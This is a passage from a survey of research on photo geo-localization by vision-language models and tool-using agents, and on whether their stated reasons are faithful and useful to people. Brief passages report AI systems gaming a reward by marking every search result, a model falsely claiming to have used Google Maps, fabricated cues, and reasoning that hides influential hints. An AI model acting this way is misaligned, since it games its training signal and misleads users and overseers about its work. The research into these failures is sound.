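### Signs that contradict the scene

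Signs are among the cues that VLMs and people cite most successfully, so their effect on predictions is worth measuring. For *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make four new versions of each of 5,111 scenes. One version had up to three pieces of text removed. The others had that text replaced with text suited to the true location, unrelated text, or the name of a place on another continent. In a check of 120 edited images, damage to the surroundings averaged 1.14 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

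They tested 20 models. Removing the text lowered every model's accuracy, and the average score fell from 47.1 to 37.7. (The score for a photograph is $100\,e^{-0.005d}$, where $d$ is the error in kilometres, so an error of about 140 km gives a score of 50.) The effect was clearer than when Xu and colleagues covered o3's top-ranked cue, perhaps because removing several signs leaves fewer cues to use. The next table compares the other versions with the text-free one.

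| Replacement text | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| Suited to the true location | −379 km |
| Unrelated | +959 km |
| Name of a distant place | +1,577 km |

The instructions for generating the unrelated text asked for a different language or script, and a Thai sign on a street in Ohio is evidence for Thailand even if it names no place. The increase for unrelated text therefore does not necessarily show that any strange sign confuses the models.

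The distant place names provide a sharper test, because a model that follows them should move its prediction toward the named place. Li and colleagues could find coordinates for the false place in 1,732 scenes. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 20.1% of predictions for these scenes fell within 50 km of the false place. Every model's predictions moved closer to it on average, but only 45% to 61% of each model's individual predictions did, so the averages come largely from big moves in some scenes. Even if a model often follows signs, a sign may not have determined its answer for a particular photograph.

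The main experiment asked for coordinates without reasons, so it shows that text influences predictions but not whether the models' stated reasons would have mentioned that influence. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues asked two models to describe the visual and written evidence and say whether they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a conflict in only 14.2% of the scenes with misleading text, and GPT-4o-mini in 32.8%. Yet Gemini's location score was higher, at 38.3 compared with 15.1. A model can apparently discount a misleading sign without mentioning a conflict, or mention the conflict and still get the location wrong. Adding a warning about conflicts raised Gemini's detection rate to 49.0% and lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 19.3%, but neither model improved at both detection and location.

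### A hint from the user

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the photograph. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) added a sentence such as "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place 0.5 to 6 km away. The hint was true but imprecise, like much of what people tell a chatbot. They tested five VLMs at 109 sites in 30 cities.

The models named the hint itself as the location in 24.6% of their answers. They did so almost as often when few people would use the place to say where they are (22.9%) as when many would (24.4%). They repeated hints within 1.5 km only slightly more often (27.4%) than those more than 3 km away (24.6%). A model would need the photograph to judge how far away a place is, but it could tell from the name alone that people rarely use an obscure museum to say where they are.

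The effect of a hint on accuracy depended on how much the photograph showed about its location. Zhang and Wang divided the sites by whether the models usually came within 1 km without a hint. At the 65 harder sites, for hints up to 3 km away, the median answer was exactly as far from the true location as the hint was. They conclude that the answer is the hint, but this is too strong, because only 29.6% of the answers at these sites named the hinted place. The median can equal the hint's distance even when most answers name somewhere else, if some of those are closer to the true location than the hint and others are farther away.

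At the 44 easier sites, the models' answers were much closer to the true location than the hint was, but a hint could still reduce accuracy. After a correction for how Zhang and Wang had sorted the sites, a nearby hint lowered the share of Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers that fell within 1 km of the true location by 8.4 percentage points. A warning that the user might be wrong raised the five models' accuracy by 3.9 points at the easier sites but had no clear effect at the harder ones, where the models had little to rely on besides the hint.

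### A checklist that did not change the answers

If a model repeats a hint because it hasn't examined the photograph properly, asking for written evidence should help. Zhang and Wang therefore had three of the models fill in a checklist before answering. The checklist, adapted from GeoRC's categories, covered infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain, and allowed "not visible" as an entry. They compared 2,538 pairs of answers from 18 sites, with the same photograph and hint in each pair.

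The checklist had no clear effect. Accuracy changed by 0.0 points at the harder sites and rose by 1.0 point at the easier ones, which could easily be due to chance. At the harder sites, the models named the hint in 22.1% of answers with or without the checklist.

Each model followed the instruction, giving the evidence in at least 99.7% of its responses. Only 7% of entries said "not visible", and none of those were for architecture. A user would therefore see an entry on the architecture even when the photograph showed too little to locate it and the model's answer was just the place the user had mentioned.

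Zhang and Wang suggest that a checklist can only reorganise evidence that a model has already extracted from the image. The result fits this explanation, but the written evidence may still have mattered, because the checklist could have corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others. At the easier sites, it also brought answers somewhat closer to the true location when the hint was more than 3 km away, with the median ratio of error to hint distance falling from 0.50 to 0.35. Replacing one checklist entry with a false one and asking for the answer again would test whether that entry affects the answer.

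### False claims about a location

Someone may want a model to check a location they already have in mind. A delivery company, for instance, could use a driver's photograph to confirm an address. Zhang and Wang tested this kind of check by asking five VLMs whether a photograph was taken within 150 m of a named place. Each model had to answer yes or no and give its confidence between 0 and 1.

The share of correct answers is a poor measure here because most of the claims were false, so a model that always said no would do well. Zhang and Wang instead used a measure called d′ (d-prime) from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a general tendency to say yes. If a model accepts a share $H$ of true claims and a share $F$ of false ones,

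$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means the model accepts false claims as readily as true ones. The value $c$ is negative for a model that tends to answer yes and positive for one that tends to answer no.

Two invented models show the difference.

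| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c | Correct answers on 100 true and 900 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 53% |
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 | 81% |

The strict model gets far more answers right, but only because most of the claims are false. Both models are equally good at telling true claims from false ones.

When false claims named places only 150 to 300 m away, the best of the five VLMs, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a d′ of 0.68. Based on its published d′ and $c$, it accepted about 79% of these false claims, compared with 93% of the true ones. When the named place was 3 to 6 km away, its d′ rose to 2.36, and it accepted about 19% of false claims. Across all distances, Claude Opus 5 accepted only 13% of false claims but also rejected more than half of the true ones.

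The photograph did influence these answers. When Zhang and Wang replaced it with one from another continent, the five models together accepted 5.0% of the claims, and with a plain grey image they accepted none. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst with the replacement photographs, accepting 18.1% of the claims.

The models' stated confidence was rarely a useful warning. They gave a confidence of 0.8 or higher for 83.8% of the false claims they accepted. This share ranged from 9.8% for Claude Opus 5 to 100% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A low score from Claude Opus 5 might therefore prompt someone to check, but a cut-off at 0.8 would have caught none of Qwen3-VL-8B's 177 mistakes.

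### Influences that the text leaves out

Another kind of intervention changes the text a model is given. *HIVE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave VLMs a picture with a caption that was either accurate or contained invented details. It used general image tasks, not geo-localization, and models that are now old. The invented details often improved accuracy. GPT-4o classified 63.9% of skin images correctly with accurate captions and 75.6% with hallucinated ones. *HIVE* also found that the hallucinated captions covered a wider range of content, so they may also have included more useful suggestions. An invented road sign could likewise help a VLM find the right country, in which case the sign would be a faithful reason without being grounded.

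Other general studies examine whether models disclose what influenced them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, inserted hints into 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. According to Young, an earlier study found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models write before answering but in only 28.6% of the answers themselves, which may be all that a user sees. The rates also depend on how acknowledgments are classified, and three methods applied to the same cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The questions were text-only, and models may disclose the influence of images less often. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites evidence that the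 reasoning of VLMs rarely mentions biases that come from an image, compared with explicit cues in the text.

Young's design would be easy to apply to geo-localization. A researcher could add the strip of tape seen on Ghana's camera car to street views of other countries, keep the cases in which the model's answer changes to Ghana, and count how many of the explanations mention the tape.

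## Systems that gather and check outside evidence

A VLM that places a street in Ghana because of a strip of tape receives no new information after it has processed the photograph. Any further reasoning draws on the same picture and training. An agent is a model that can also call tools, which are programs that return new information, such as an enlarged crop or search results. The model processes each result before choosing its next step.

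This lets an agent test its guess as a hypothesis. Suppose the agent places the Czech road in Bavaria because of the bollard. If the guess is right, German bollards should look like the one in the image. The agent can enlarge the bollard, search for pictures of bollards in Germany and its neighbours, compare them with the crop, and move its answer to Czechia if the Czech ones fit better. The choice of search matters a lot, because a search for Bavarian villages near spruce forests would find plenty of them even if the road is in Czechia, and so would not help the agent decide between the two countries.

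NAVIG's Searcher looked things up once, before a separate model made the guess. *GeoVista*, which appeared in November 2025, works in a loop. At each turn, the model writes a thought and then either calls a tool or answers. One tool enlarges part of the picture, and the other runs a web search that returns up to ten text documents. The developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained it to imitate 2,000 example searches generated with another VLM, and then trained it further with GRPO. The reward was 4 for the right city, 2 for the right state or province, 1 for the right country and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on what the model searched for or whether the results supported its answer.

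On GeoBench, the developers' own test set of photographs, street panoramas and satellite images from 108 cities, GeoVista named the right city for 72.7% of the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM it was trained from, got 32.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 73.3%. Three other open VLMs of the same size with the same tools reached only 11% to 31%, so access to a search engine is not enough for good results. But GeoVista was also trained on 12,000 labelled images, and its ablations remove stages of training rather than the search tool, so they don't show how much searching contributed. GeoVista also did less well on a different set of photographs, Im2GPS3k. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* reports that it placed 44.6% of them within 750 km of the correct location, while GLOBE, which started from the same VLM and does not search, placed 64.6%.

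### Deciding which results to trust

An agent can find the right page and ignore it, or follow a wrong one. *REVERSE*, from May 2026, therefore requires the model to list the numbers of the results that match the photograph after each search, or give an empty list if none do. The model is a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, with three tools. The zoom tool enlarges a region of the photograph. The image-search tool sends a region to Google Lens and returns up to ten page titles with their sources. The text-search tool returns up to five web excerpts per query.

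The published log for a photograph of a round stone instrument shows every step. The model first wrote that the object appeared to be a sundial or an astronomical instrument, and sent the whole photograph to the image search. All ten results were about Jantar Mantar, an eighteenth-century observatory in Jaipur, India. The model marked the first five as useful, identified the instrument as the Jai Prakash Yantra, and searched for the observatory's coordinates. It answered with the coordinates from the first text result, 26.9215, 75.8213, which are 3.4 km from the location recorded with the photograph. If the identification is right, the recorded location is probably less accurate than the model's answer.

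During training, a program compares the model's list with labels that record which results are useful. It scores the list with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of useful and useless results that the model marked, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of useful and useless results that it left out. Suppose a search for the Czech bollard returns ten pages, four of which are useful.

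| Pages the model marks | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.57 | 0 |
| Three useful, one useless | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Four useless | 0 | −0.67 |

A model that marks everything would get a reward of 0.57 under F1 but 0 under MCC. *REVERSE* reports that models quickly learn to mark everything when the score can't be negative.

The teacher model, Kimi-K2.6, produces the labels, so if it relied on a misleading page, training rewards the smaller model for relying on that page too. The reward also includes a fixed bonus for each valid text query, regardless of what the query finds. The developers call this a reward for "query utility", but it only encourages the model to search.

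Removing the reward for marking lowered accuracy at 25 km on Im2GPS3k from 45.4% to 43.6%, and removing the reward for queries lowered it to 43.0%. These ablations used a model that had completed only the easier part of the reinforcement learning. Elsewhere, the paper reports 46.2% for what seems to be the same model, so differences of about two points may partly reflect variation between runs.

Before any training, the VLM used the tools badly. Giving it all three raised its share of usable answers from 71% to 83%, but lowered the share of all photographs located to within 750 km from 62.6% to 60.9%. Among usable answers, the share within 750 km fell from 88% to 73%, though the newly answered photographs may have been harder. In one example, the image search identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. The untrained model dismissed the result because the buildings looked like Chicago's,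 then settled on Chicago after another search. After training, the model accepted the result and answered New York. *SpotAgent* (2026) also found that a model needs examples of tool use. Without them, it called tools less often and frequently got the format wrong.

### Support, refute or refine

An agent that considers only one place may look only for evidence that supports it. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (August 2026) introduced GeoPAVE, a system that starts with up to three candidates. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.0 Flash proposes them in a single pass. Each candidate has coordinates, a confidence between 0 and 1, a written reason, and tags for what remains uncertain, such as unreadable text or conflicting cues. GeoPAVE applies fixed rules to these tags to choose its checks. It can read text in the photograph, search the web, or use a map to look up the businesses,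 elevation and water near a candidate.

Each check produces an evidence record that lists the candidate, the source, the finding, a short reason, and one of three decisions. "Support" raises the candidate's score and "refute" lowers it. "Refine" adjusts the location or adds detail, such as a street address. A record can also veto a candidate, which removes it regardless of its score. The highest-scoring remaining candidate becomes the answer.

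With invented scores, the checks on the Czech road might go as follows.

| Evidence record | Decision | Bavaria | Western Czechia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The map shows farms near the Bavarian point | Support | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The map shows farms near the Czech point | Support | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A web page shows that German bollards have a different reflector | Refute | 0.35 | 0.45 |

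Only the last record changes the ranking. The farms raise both scores equally, which is correct because both regions have many farms. If the mismatched reflector triggered a veto, Bavaria would drop out even with a score of 0.95. A veto helps if the web page is right, but a page with a wrong picture could eliminate the correct place.

Each record includes a score change set by a rule, but the model also rereads all the evidence and produces new confidence values, so adding up these changes might not give the final score.

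In one published case, GeoPAVE corrected its first guess. The photograph showed a wholesale market with lorries, and the candidates included markets called Central de Abasto in Mexico City and Guadalajara. Mexico City had the highest score at first. A map check showed that the businesses near the Mexico City point did not fit the scene, while those near the Guadalajara point included market businesses. GeoPAVE switched to Guadalajara, which was correct.

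However, Mexico City has a huge wholesale market of that name, so a map check at the right spot there should also have found market businesses. The check may have exposed a badly placed point rather than a wrong city. In another case, the same kind of check could reject the right city because the point was a kilometre off.

GeoPAVE's checks failed to catch an error of about 16,120 km on a photograph from Melbourne. The system read the shop name "KICKZ" and proposed a shop of that name in Munich. It then searched for evidence that fitted Munich but did not test whether the name was unique to that city. Web searches might have shown whether it was, but they failed. Finding the Munich shop on a map shows only that the shop exists, and is no evidence against another city with a shop of the same name.

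For a photo of a Moscow street at night, GeoPAVE's first stage proposed several cities but not Moscow. The web searches that could have added it failed, and misleading information about nearby businesses led GeoPAVE to choose Sydney. Refuting a wrong candidate helps only if the right one is on the list or a later search adds it.

### Rules that people can read and edit

GeoSkill, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, consults a library of general geographic rules, called skills, rather than looking for facts about a single photograph as GeoPAVE does. It revises the library between rounds of testing. To build the library, GPT-5.2 divided explanations by GeoGuessr champions into observations, reasoning and conclusions, dropped remarks that applied only to one scene, and rewrote the rest as short rules. Each skill lists the relevant region and visual cues, the game it came from,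 and a confidence value based on the expert's wording.

In one example, an expert saw Cyrillic writing, a dry steppe road and mountains, and preferred Kyrgyzstan to Kazakhstan because of the mountains. The resulting skill is to tell the two countries apart using mountains together with country-specific signs and number plates. A second skill, drawn from a failed attempt, is to avoid choosing Kazakhstan based only on Cyrillic writing and a dry road. The first skill has a confidence of 0.93 because the expert wrote "likely", so the number reflects how sure the expert sounded rather than how often the rule works.

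For a new photograph, a VLM first records features such as script, road markings and vegetation. A search program retrieves the seven skills that fit best and puts those about broad regions before those about local details. The VLM must then connect each major claim in its answer to both a visible feature and a skill.

To revise the library, Yang and colleagues run the system on photographs with known locations. GPT-5.2 reads the failed attempts and writes new skills to prevent similar mistakes. The system then merges overlapping skills and deletes skills with low confidence or that repeatedly lead to errors. The library grew from 1,080 skills to 1,510 over two rounds and shrank to 1,425 in the third.

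They tested what the skills contribute by changing which ones the VLM received. The table shows accuracy on the scenes in GeoRC.

| Skills supplied | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 24.4% |
| Chosen at random | 11.8% | 27.1% |
| Relevant, in shuffled order | 15.4% | 32.1% |
| Relevant, from broad to local | 16.5% | 34.2% |

The random skills helped much less, even though they also make the prompt longer and remind the VLM to think about geography, so most of the gain comes from supplying relevant rules. Revising the library mattered more than the experts' original rules, since the first version reached only 12.5% accuracy within 25 km. But as with GeoSkill's agreement with experts, some of the gain could come from overlap between the scenes used to build the library and the test scenes.

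People can inspect the library and find faulty rules. Two of the published examples are almost identical, both with a confidence of 0.95, although merging should have combined them. Both begin with a garbled instruction to favour the region "unknown" when banana plants and palms appear together, and only later give the sensible advice that a narrow tropical lane does not by itself indicate East Africa. A person can correct such a rule directly, or delete it and run the same photograph again to see whether it affected the answer.

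### Correcting a guess or finding the photograph

If a search improves an answer, the agent may have corrected a wrong hypothesis, or it may have found the same photograph on a page that names the place. Finding the photograph is useful to a journalist, but it doesn't require reasoning about cues in the image, and it isn't possible if the photograph has never been online.

*GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) runs a reverse image search and gives Gemini 2.0 Flash the text of the top web pages, along with coordinates from a database of geotagged images. A separate program compares the photograph with the picture found online. If it finds at least 50 matching points and at least half fit a single geometric transformation, the system accepts the search-based answer. Otherwise, the system accepts that answer only if a similarity score is high enough, and uses an existing method if not.

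Im2GPS3k consists of Flickr photographs, and many systems search databases that also come from Flickr. Le-Duc and colleagues used OpenStreetView-5M instead, to reduce the risk that the database contained information about the test photographs. A web search could still find a test photograph, however. The matching program is meant to accept a different picture of the same building, but it would also accept another copy of the test photograph. *REVERSE* has the same problem because its image search did not exclude sites such as Flickr that can reveal a photograph's coordinates. Its developers report seeing no sign of leaked answers.

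The next table compares each system with the closest available version that lacks outside evidence. GeoPAVE's figures are for PAVED, its developers' set of 2,524 street views near places where users of the Foursquare app had checked in. The other figures are for Im2GPS3k.

| System | Closest distance | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoSearch, compared with the database method it extends | 13.5% → 23.5% (1 km) | 36.3% → 54.9% | 50.5% → 66.9% | 67.0% → 79.6% |
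| REVERSE, compared with location training alone | 18.1% → 22.5% (1 km) | 42.5% → 48.3% | 57.6% → 59.3% | 74.8% → 73.5% |
| GeoPAVE, compared with its first stage alone | 12.7% → 16.9% (500 m) | 56.6% → 60.0% | 66.3% → 69.4% | 85.4% → 85.9% |

GeoSearch has the largest gains and is also the system most likely to benefit from a matching picture. Besides adding search, Le-Duc and colleagues trained new encoders. Comparing accuracy on photographs with an identical copy online, with only a different picture of the same scene, and with no match would show how much each contributes.

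REVERSE placed more photographs within 25 km than the location-only version did, but slightly fewer within 750 km. If the tools had often corrected answers that were in the wrong country, both figures should have risen. Either the tools mostly refined guesses that were already roughly correct, or they corrected some large errors and caused about as many others. Only REVERSE was trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

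The tool ablation in *REVERSE* can't settle this. Its "no tool" row repeats the results of the untrained VLM. All the figures for one or two tools are whole percentages, which is unlikely with 2,997 photographs, so they probably come from a much smaller sample. With that caveat, image search alone placed 48.0% of photographs within 25 km, almost the same as all three tools together. REVERSE did worse on YFCC4k, a set of mostly everyday Flickr scenes, placing 27.5% within 25 km. Its developers explain that image search often returns nothing specific for such scenes.

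GeoPAVE provides better evidence of correction because its published tools search the web by text, which makes them less likely to find the same photograph. Verification placed about 105 more of the 2,524 street views within 500 m, but only about 12 more within 750 km. This pattern would appear if the model had already identified the city and then looked up a shop's address there. When web search was removed, accuracy at 500 m fell to 11.9%, below the 12.7% of the first stage alone. The text and map checks therefore did not improve accuracy at this distance without web search.

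GeoPAVE's biggest gain at 750 km came from its first stage, which asks the model for several candidates and their uncertainties before any search. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, this stage raised the share of PAVED images placed within 750 km from 78.8% to 85.4%. The developers found a similar gain at 750 km with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, from 52.9% to 62.3%, and attribute it to verification. They don't report the first stage separately for that model, so the gain could also come from the way the first stage asks for guesses. On Im2GPS3k, GeoPAVE placed 52.3% of images within 25 km, 1.1 points more than Gemini 3.0 Flash alone but less than the 56.5% that GPT-5.5 reached without GeoPAVE.

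To measure correction more directly, *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* defines correction recall at a distance $r$ as the share of photographs first placed more than $r$ from their true location that end up within $r$ after verification. If 400 first predictions are more than 750 km off and verification brings 40 of them within that distance, correction recall is 10%. The measure ignores correct predictions that verification makes wrong. It would still be 10% if verification also moved 40 correct predictions beyond 750 km, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. A user deciding whether to turn on verification would also need to know how many correct predictions it makes wrong. The paper also reports that GeoPAVE's first candidates cover the true location more often than those of the other agents, especially within 10 km, but this result concerns guesses made before verification.

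### What a search log leaves out

A log of tool calls shows which searches took place, while a model's own account of them can be false. In GeoRC, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have checked a Ukrainian scene on Google Maps, although it had no access to any tools. When a program runs each search and records the results, readers can check such claims against the record. They can also open the pages about the Jaipur observatory and check whether they show the instrument in the photograph. REVERSE saves its search results, which helps because web pages and rankings change.

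The log does not show why the model marks some results as useful and not others. For the Jaipur photograph, REVERSE marked the fifth result, a travel blog whose title names only the observatory, but not the eighth, a Tripadvisor page whose title names the exact instrument. Training rewards marks that agree with Kimi's labels, whether or not the marked pages influenced the answer, so the marked pages may not be the ones the model relied on.

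The Jaipur coordinates match those on the web page to four decimal places, so the model almost certainly copied them. But it may not have needed the image search to recognise the observatory, which is famous enough to appear in its training data. Researchers could test this by rerunning the model with search results about a similar observatory in another city. If it still answered Jaipur, the original results may only have confirmed what it would have answered without them.

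A long log can also make the checks seem more important than they were. For a suburban street in South Africa, GeoPAVE initially gave Johannesburg a confidence of 0.60, Pretoria 0.30 and Durban 0.10. It searched the web for countries with yellow road edges and left-hand traffic, then checked exact points in Johannesburg and Pretoria on a map. It rejected both points because their dense surroundings did not fit the hilly sports field in the photograph, and returned a general location for Johannesburg, 8 km from the true one. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* contrasts this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose Pretoria without any checks and was 50 km off, but GeoPAVE had already ranked Johannesburg first before it ran any searches.

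## What people can do with the stated reasons

*Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* and many of the other works above assume that somebody will read the evidence a model gives. *GeoRC* makes the most direct case for reading it, arguing that even a non-expert can check whether the lane markings or writing in an expert's explanation are in the photograph, and that such explanations teach non-experts to locate photographs. It did not test either claim on non-experts, and a VLM's explanation may not work as well as an expert's.

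People could use stated reasons to spot a wrong prediction, to correct it, or to learn to do the task without the model. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a reader who knows what German bollards look like can reject Bavaria for the photograph of the Czech road and still not know which country is right.

### What a test of each use would measure

To test whether reasons help people spot errors, a researcher could show one group photographs with predicted locations and another group the same photographs and predictions with the model's reasons. Both groups would judge whether each prediction is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of AI answers to science and mathematics problems, deducted $0.25 from participants' bonus for each incorrect judgment, which discourages them from accepting answers carelessly.

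The results have to be reported separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose that reasons raise the share of right predictions that people accept from 84% to 93%, and the share of wrong ones from 50% to 69%. The measure d′, which Zhang and Wang used to score VLMs, stays at about 1, so people have become more trusting without getting better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the accuracy of their judgments still rises from 77% to 81%, but only because they accept more of its predictions.

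A test of repair must also record people's own guesses before they see the model's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recorded each team's answer to quiz questions before showing the team two AI systems' guesses, confidence scores and explanations. For photographs, the researcher would measure how far people's guesses were from the true location before and after they saw the model's location and reasons, and would need a comparison group that saw the location without reasons. The researcher would also have to count cases where people abandoned a good guess for a worse one.

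A test of whether people learn from the stated reasons has to measure how well they locate photographs without the model. One group would study predictions with reasons and another would study predictions without them, and both would later locate new photographs by themselves. Both groups would need the correct locations and equal study time, since looking at labelled photographs is good practice even without reasons.

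Nobody appears to have published a controlled study in which people see predicted locations with and without reasons. Durrieu and colleagues, whose heat maps highlight objects in street views, leave human evaluation to future work.

### Voting for the better explanation

The closest substitute comes from the public voting site described in *GeoArena* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Visitors submitted a photograph, read explanations of its location from two anonymous models, and voted for the better one. Longer explanations tended to win. In a regression, each one-unit increase in normalised length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.7 (coefficient 0.526).

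Preferring longer explanations isn't necessarily a mistake, because they can contain more evidence. When experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons, using search engines and maps to check the facts, they agreed with the visitors in 78. In the 62 comparisons where both groups chose a winner, they chose the same one 57 times. But the experts judged the quality of the geographic argument, which can be high even if the location is wrong. Every voter also saw reasons, so the votes can't show whether reasons help anyone reject a bad prediction.

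### Turning a cue into a search

People often need to look something up to spot or fix an error. Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, studied such searches with an early chat assistant, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They recruited 60 people on a university campus and randomly assigned them to use either Microsoft Bing or Bing Chat, which ran on ChatGPT. Each person played six two-minute rounds of a game like GeoGuessr and could search only with text, so the assistant never saw the photographs.

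People using ordinary search (Bing) averaged 3,189 of 5,000 possible points, and people using the chat assistant (Bing Chat) averaged 2,725. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between rounds, the advantage of ordinary search was about 500 points (p = 0.04). The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the model, as described, did not account for differences in players' skill. Wazzan and colleagues also excluded five people who never used their search tool, which left 29 with Bing and 26 with Bing Chat.

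The two groups phrased their cues differently. Bing users entered about two queries per round, averaging 4.2 words each, and tended to add words when they tried again. Bing Chat users entered about one query per round, averaging 6.1 words, and tended to reword it. Questions made up 73% of Bing Chat queries and 17% of Bing queries. For the words "Camuzzi gas del sur", Bing Chat correctly identified a gas company in Argentina, while Bing showed a map of Ushuaia, the city in the picture. None of the Bing Chat users opened the "Learn more" links that came with the answers, so source links may be of little use to a reader in a hurry.

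Players in both groups relied mostly on text they could copy, such as street and business names. One said that describing the surroundings to the chatbot often gave poor results, and another found it hard to describe a building's architecture in a search. A VLM's stated reasons could supply the words. Someone who would not have noticed a roadside post can search for "white bollard with orange reflector" if the phrase appears in a model's reasons. This is a good argument for using reasons to repair predictions, but the study did not test it, because the players had to find and describe every cue themselves.

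### Disaster photographs and ten candidate places

In disaster mapping, people already check locations. Since 2017, volunteers for the PhotoMappers project have located photographs of storms, floods and other disasters, mostly in the United States, so that emergency managers can see conditions on the ground. A separate team reviews the locations. During Hurricane Ian in 2022, the volunteers located 457 photographs in three days.

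In *A Decade of PhotoMappers*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this work models could do. They assembled 12,663 of the project's photographs and paired each with a street view and an overhead image of the place the volunteers had identified. An image encoder called DINOv3 ranked candidate places by how closely their images resembled the disaster photograph. It ranked the volunteers' location first for 36.2% of 2,347 test photographs.

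An extra step that discourages matching several photographs to one place raised this to 40.9%, and put the volunteers' location among the top ten for 69.5% of the photographs. That step suits a test in which every photograph has a different location, but it would be less suitable after a flood, when several people may photograph the same junction.

To study reasoning, Li and colleagues drew up 30 indicators, such as the direction of a road, the outline of a building and the sign on a shop. VLMs judged how well each indicator supported a match between the disaster photograph and the images of the place, on a scale from 0 to 2. The comparison with reference scores used quadratic weighted kappa:

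$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one source gave score $i$ and the other gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often chance would produce that pair. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

| Evidence judged | Qwen3.6-27B | InternVL3-8B |
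|---|---|---|
| Overall consistency of the scene | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Shop signs and similar commercial signs | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Large structures such as water towers | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Average over all 30 indicators | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The reference scores came from another VLM, Qwen-3.8-Max. Two experts reviewed a tenth of the sample. Each agreed with the model's scores about 96% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 93% of the time. One would expect this pattern if both started from the model's scores and changed the ones that looked wrong, so the agreement rates don't show how the experts would have scored the images without seeing the model's scores.

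Li and colleagues conclude that locating an image and reasoning about it are related but distinct capabilities. Their experiments can't show this for any single model, because DINOv3 ranked places without giving reasons, while the two VLMs judged evidence without locating anything. Showing it would require measuring how often the same VLM gets the place right but the evidence wrong.

The results suggest how models and volunteers could divide the work. The ranking often narrows the search to ten places, and someone then has to find the sign or water tower that identifies the right one. VLMs were least reliable at judging this kind of evidence, and Li and colleagues recommend leaving ambiguous cases to people. They did not measure whether volunteers would be faster or more accurate if given the ten candidates.

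### Explanations and over-reliance in other tasks

Researchers have compared AI answers with and without explanations on other tasks. The results are only indirect evidence about geo-localization, and most are discouraging. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), explanations did not help people match their trust to the model's reliability, and any change in the accuracy of their decisions was a slight decrease. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) found that people changed their answers more when the AI's advice came with an explanation, and that the explanation did not have to be good.

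Fluent text may make this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or logical.

By contrast, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title using maze-solving tasks. Mazes may be a favourable case, because everything needed to check a route is in the maze, but a photograph of a bollard doesn't show what bollards look like across the border. If that difference matters, stated reasons should help most when they come with something to compare, such as pictures of German and Czech bollards side by side.

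*Believing without Seeing* (2025) uses a design that would suit such a test. Participants saw a VLM's answer alone, then with its explanation, and then with scores for qualities such as visual fidelity and contrastiveness. Visual fidelity is similar to whether a cue is grounded, and contrastiveness to whether it is discriminative.

### Invented cues that fit the right answer

James Hays, who co-developed IM2GPS and GeoRC, says in a Georgia Tech article (2026) that experts found many suspicious or hallucinated cues when they audited VLMs' explanations. He asks why these cues so often agree with the correct location. He believes that a model recognises Italy, for example, for many reasons at once and then goes "hunting for evidence to support that", some of it real and some fabricated.

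Part of the pattern is unsurprising, because the strongest VLMs in GeoRC usually named the right country, so most cues that fit a model's answer also fit the correct one. It is more revealing that the invented cues fit the answer. If a model had chosen Italy because of a sign that does not exist, it would have been right only by luck. An invented cue beside a correct answer therefore suggests that the model reached that answer some other way, although the real cues in the same explanation may have contributed.

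A reader might still hope to use invented cues as a warning that an answer is wrong. Whether this works depends on how often such cues accompany right and wrong answers, which GeoRC does not count. In a hypothetical case, a model locates 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a careful reader rejects every answer whose explanation contains an invented cue.

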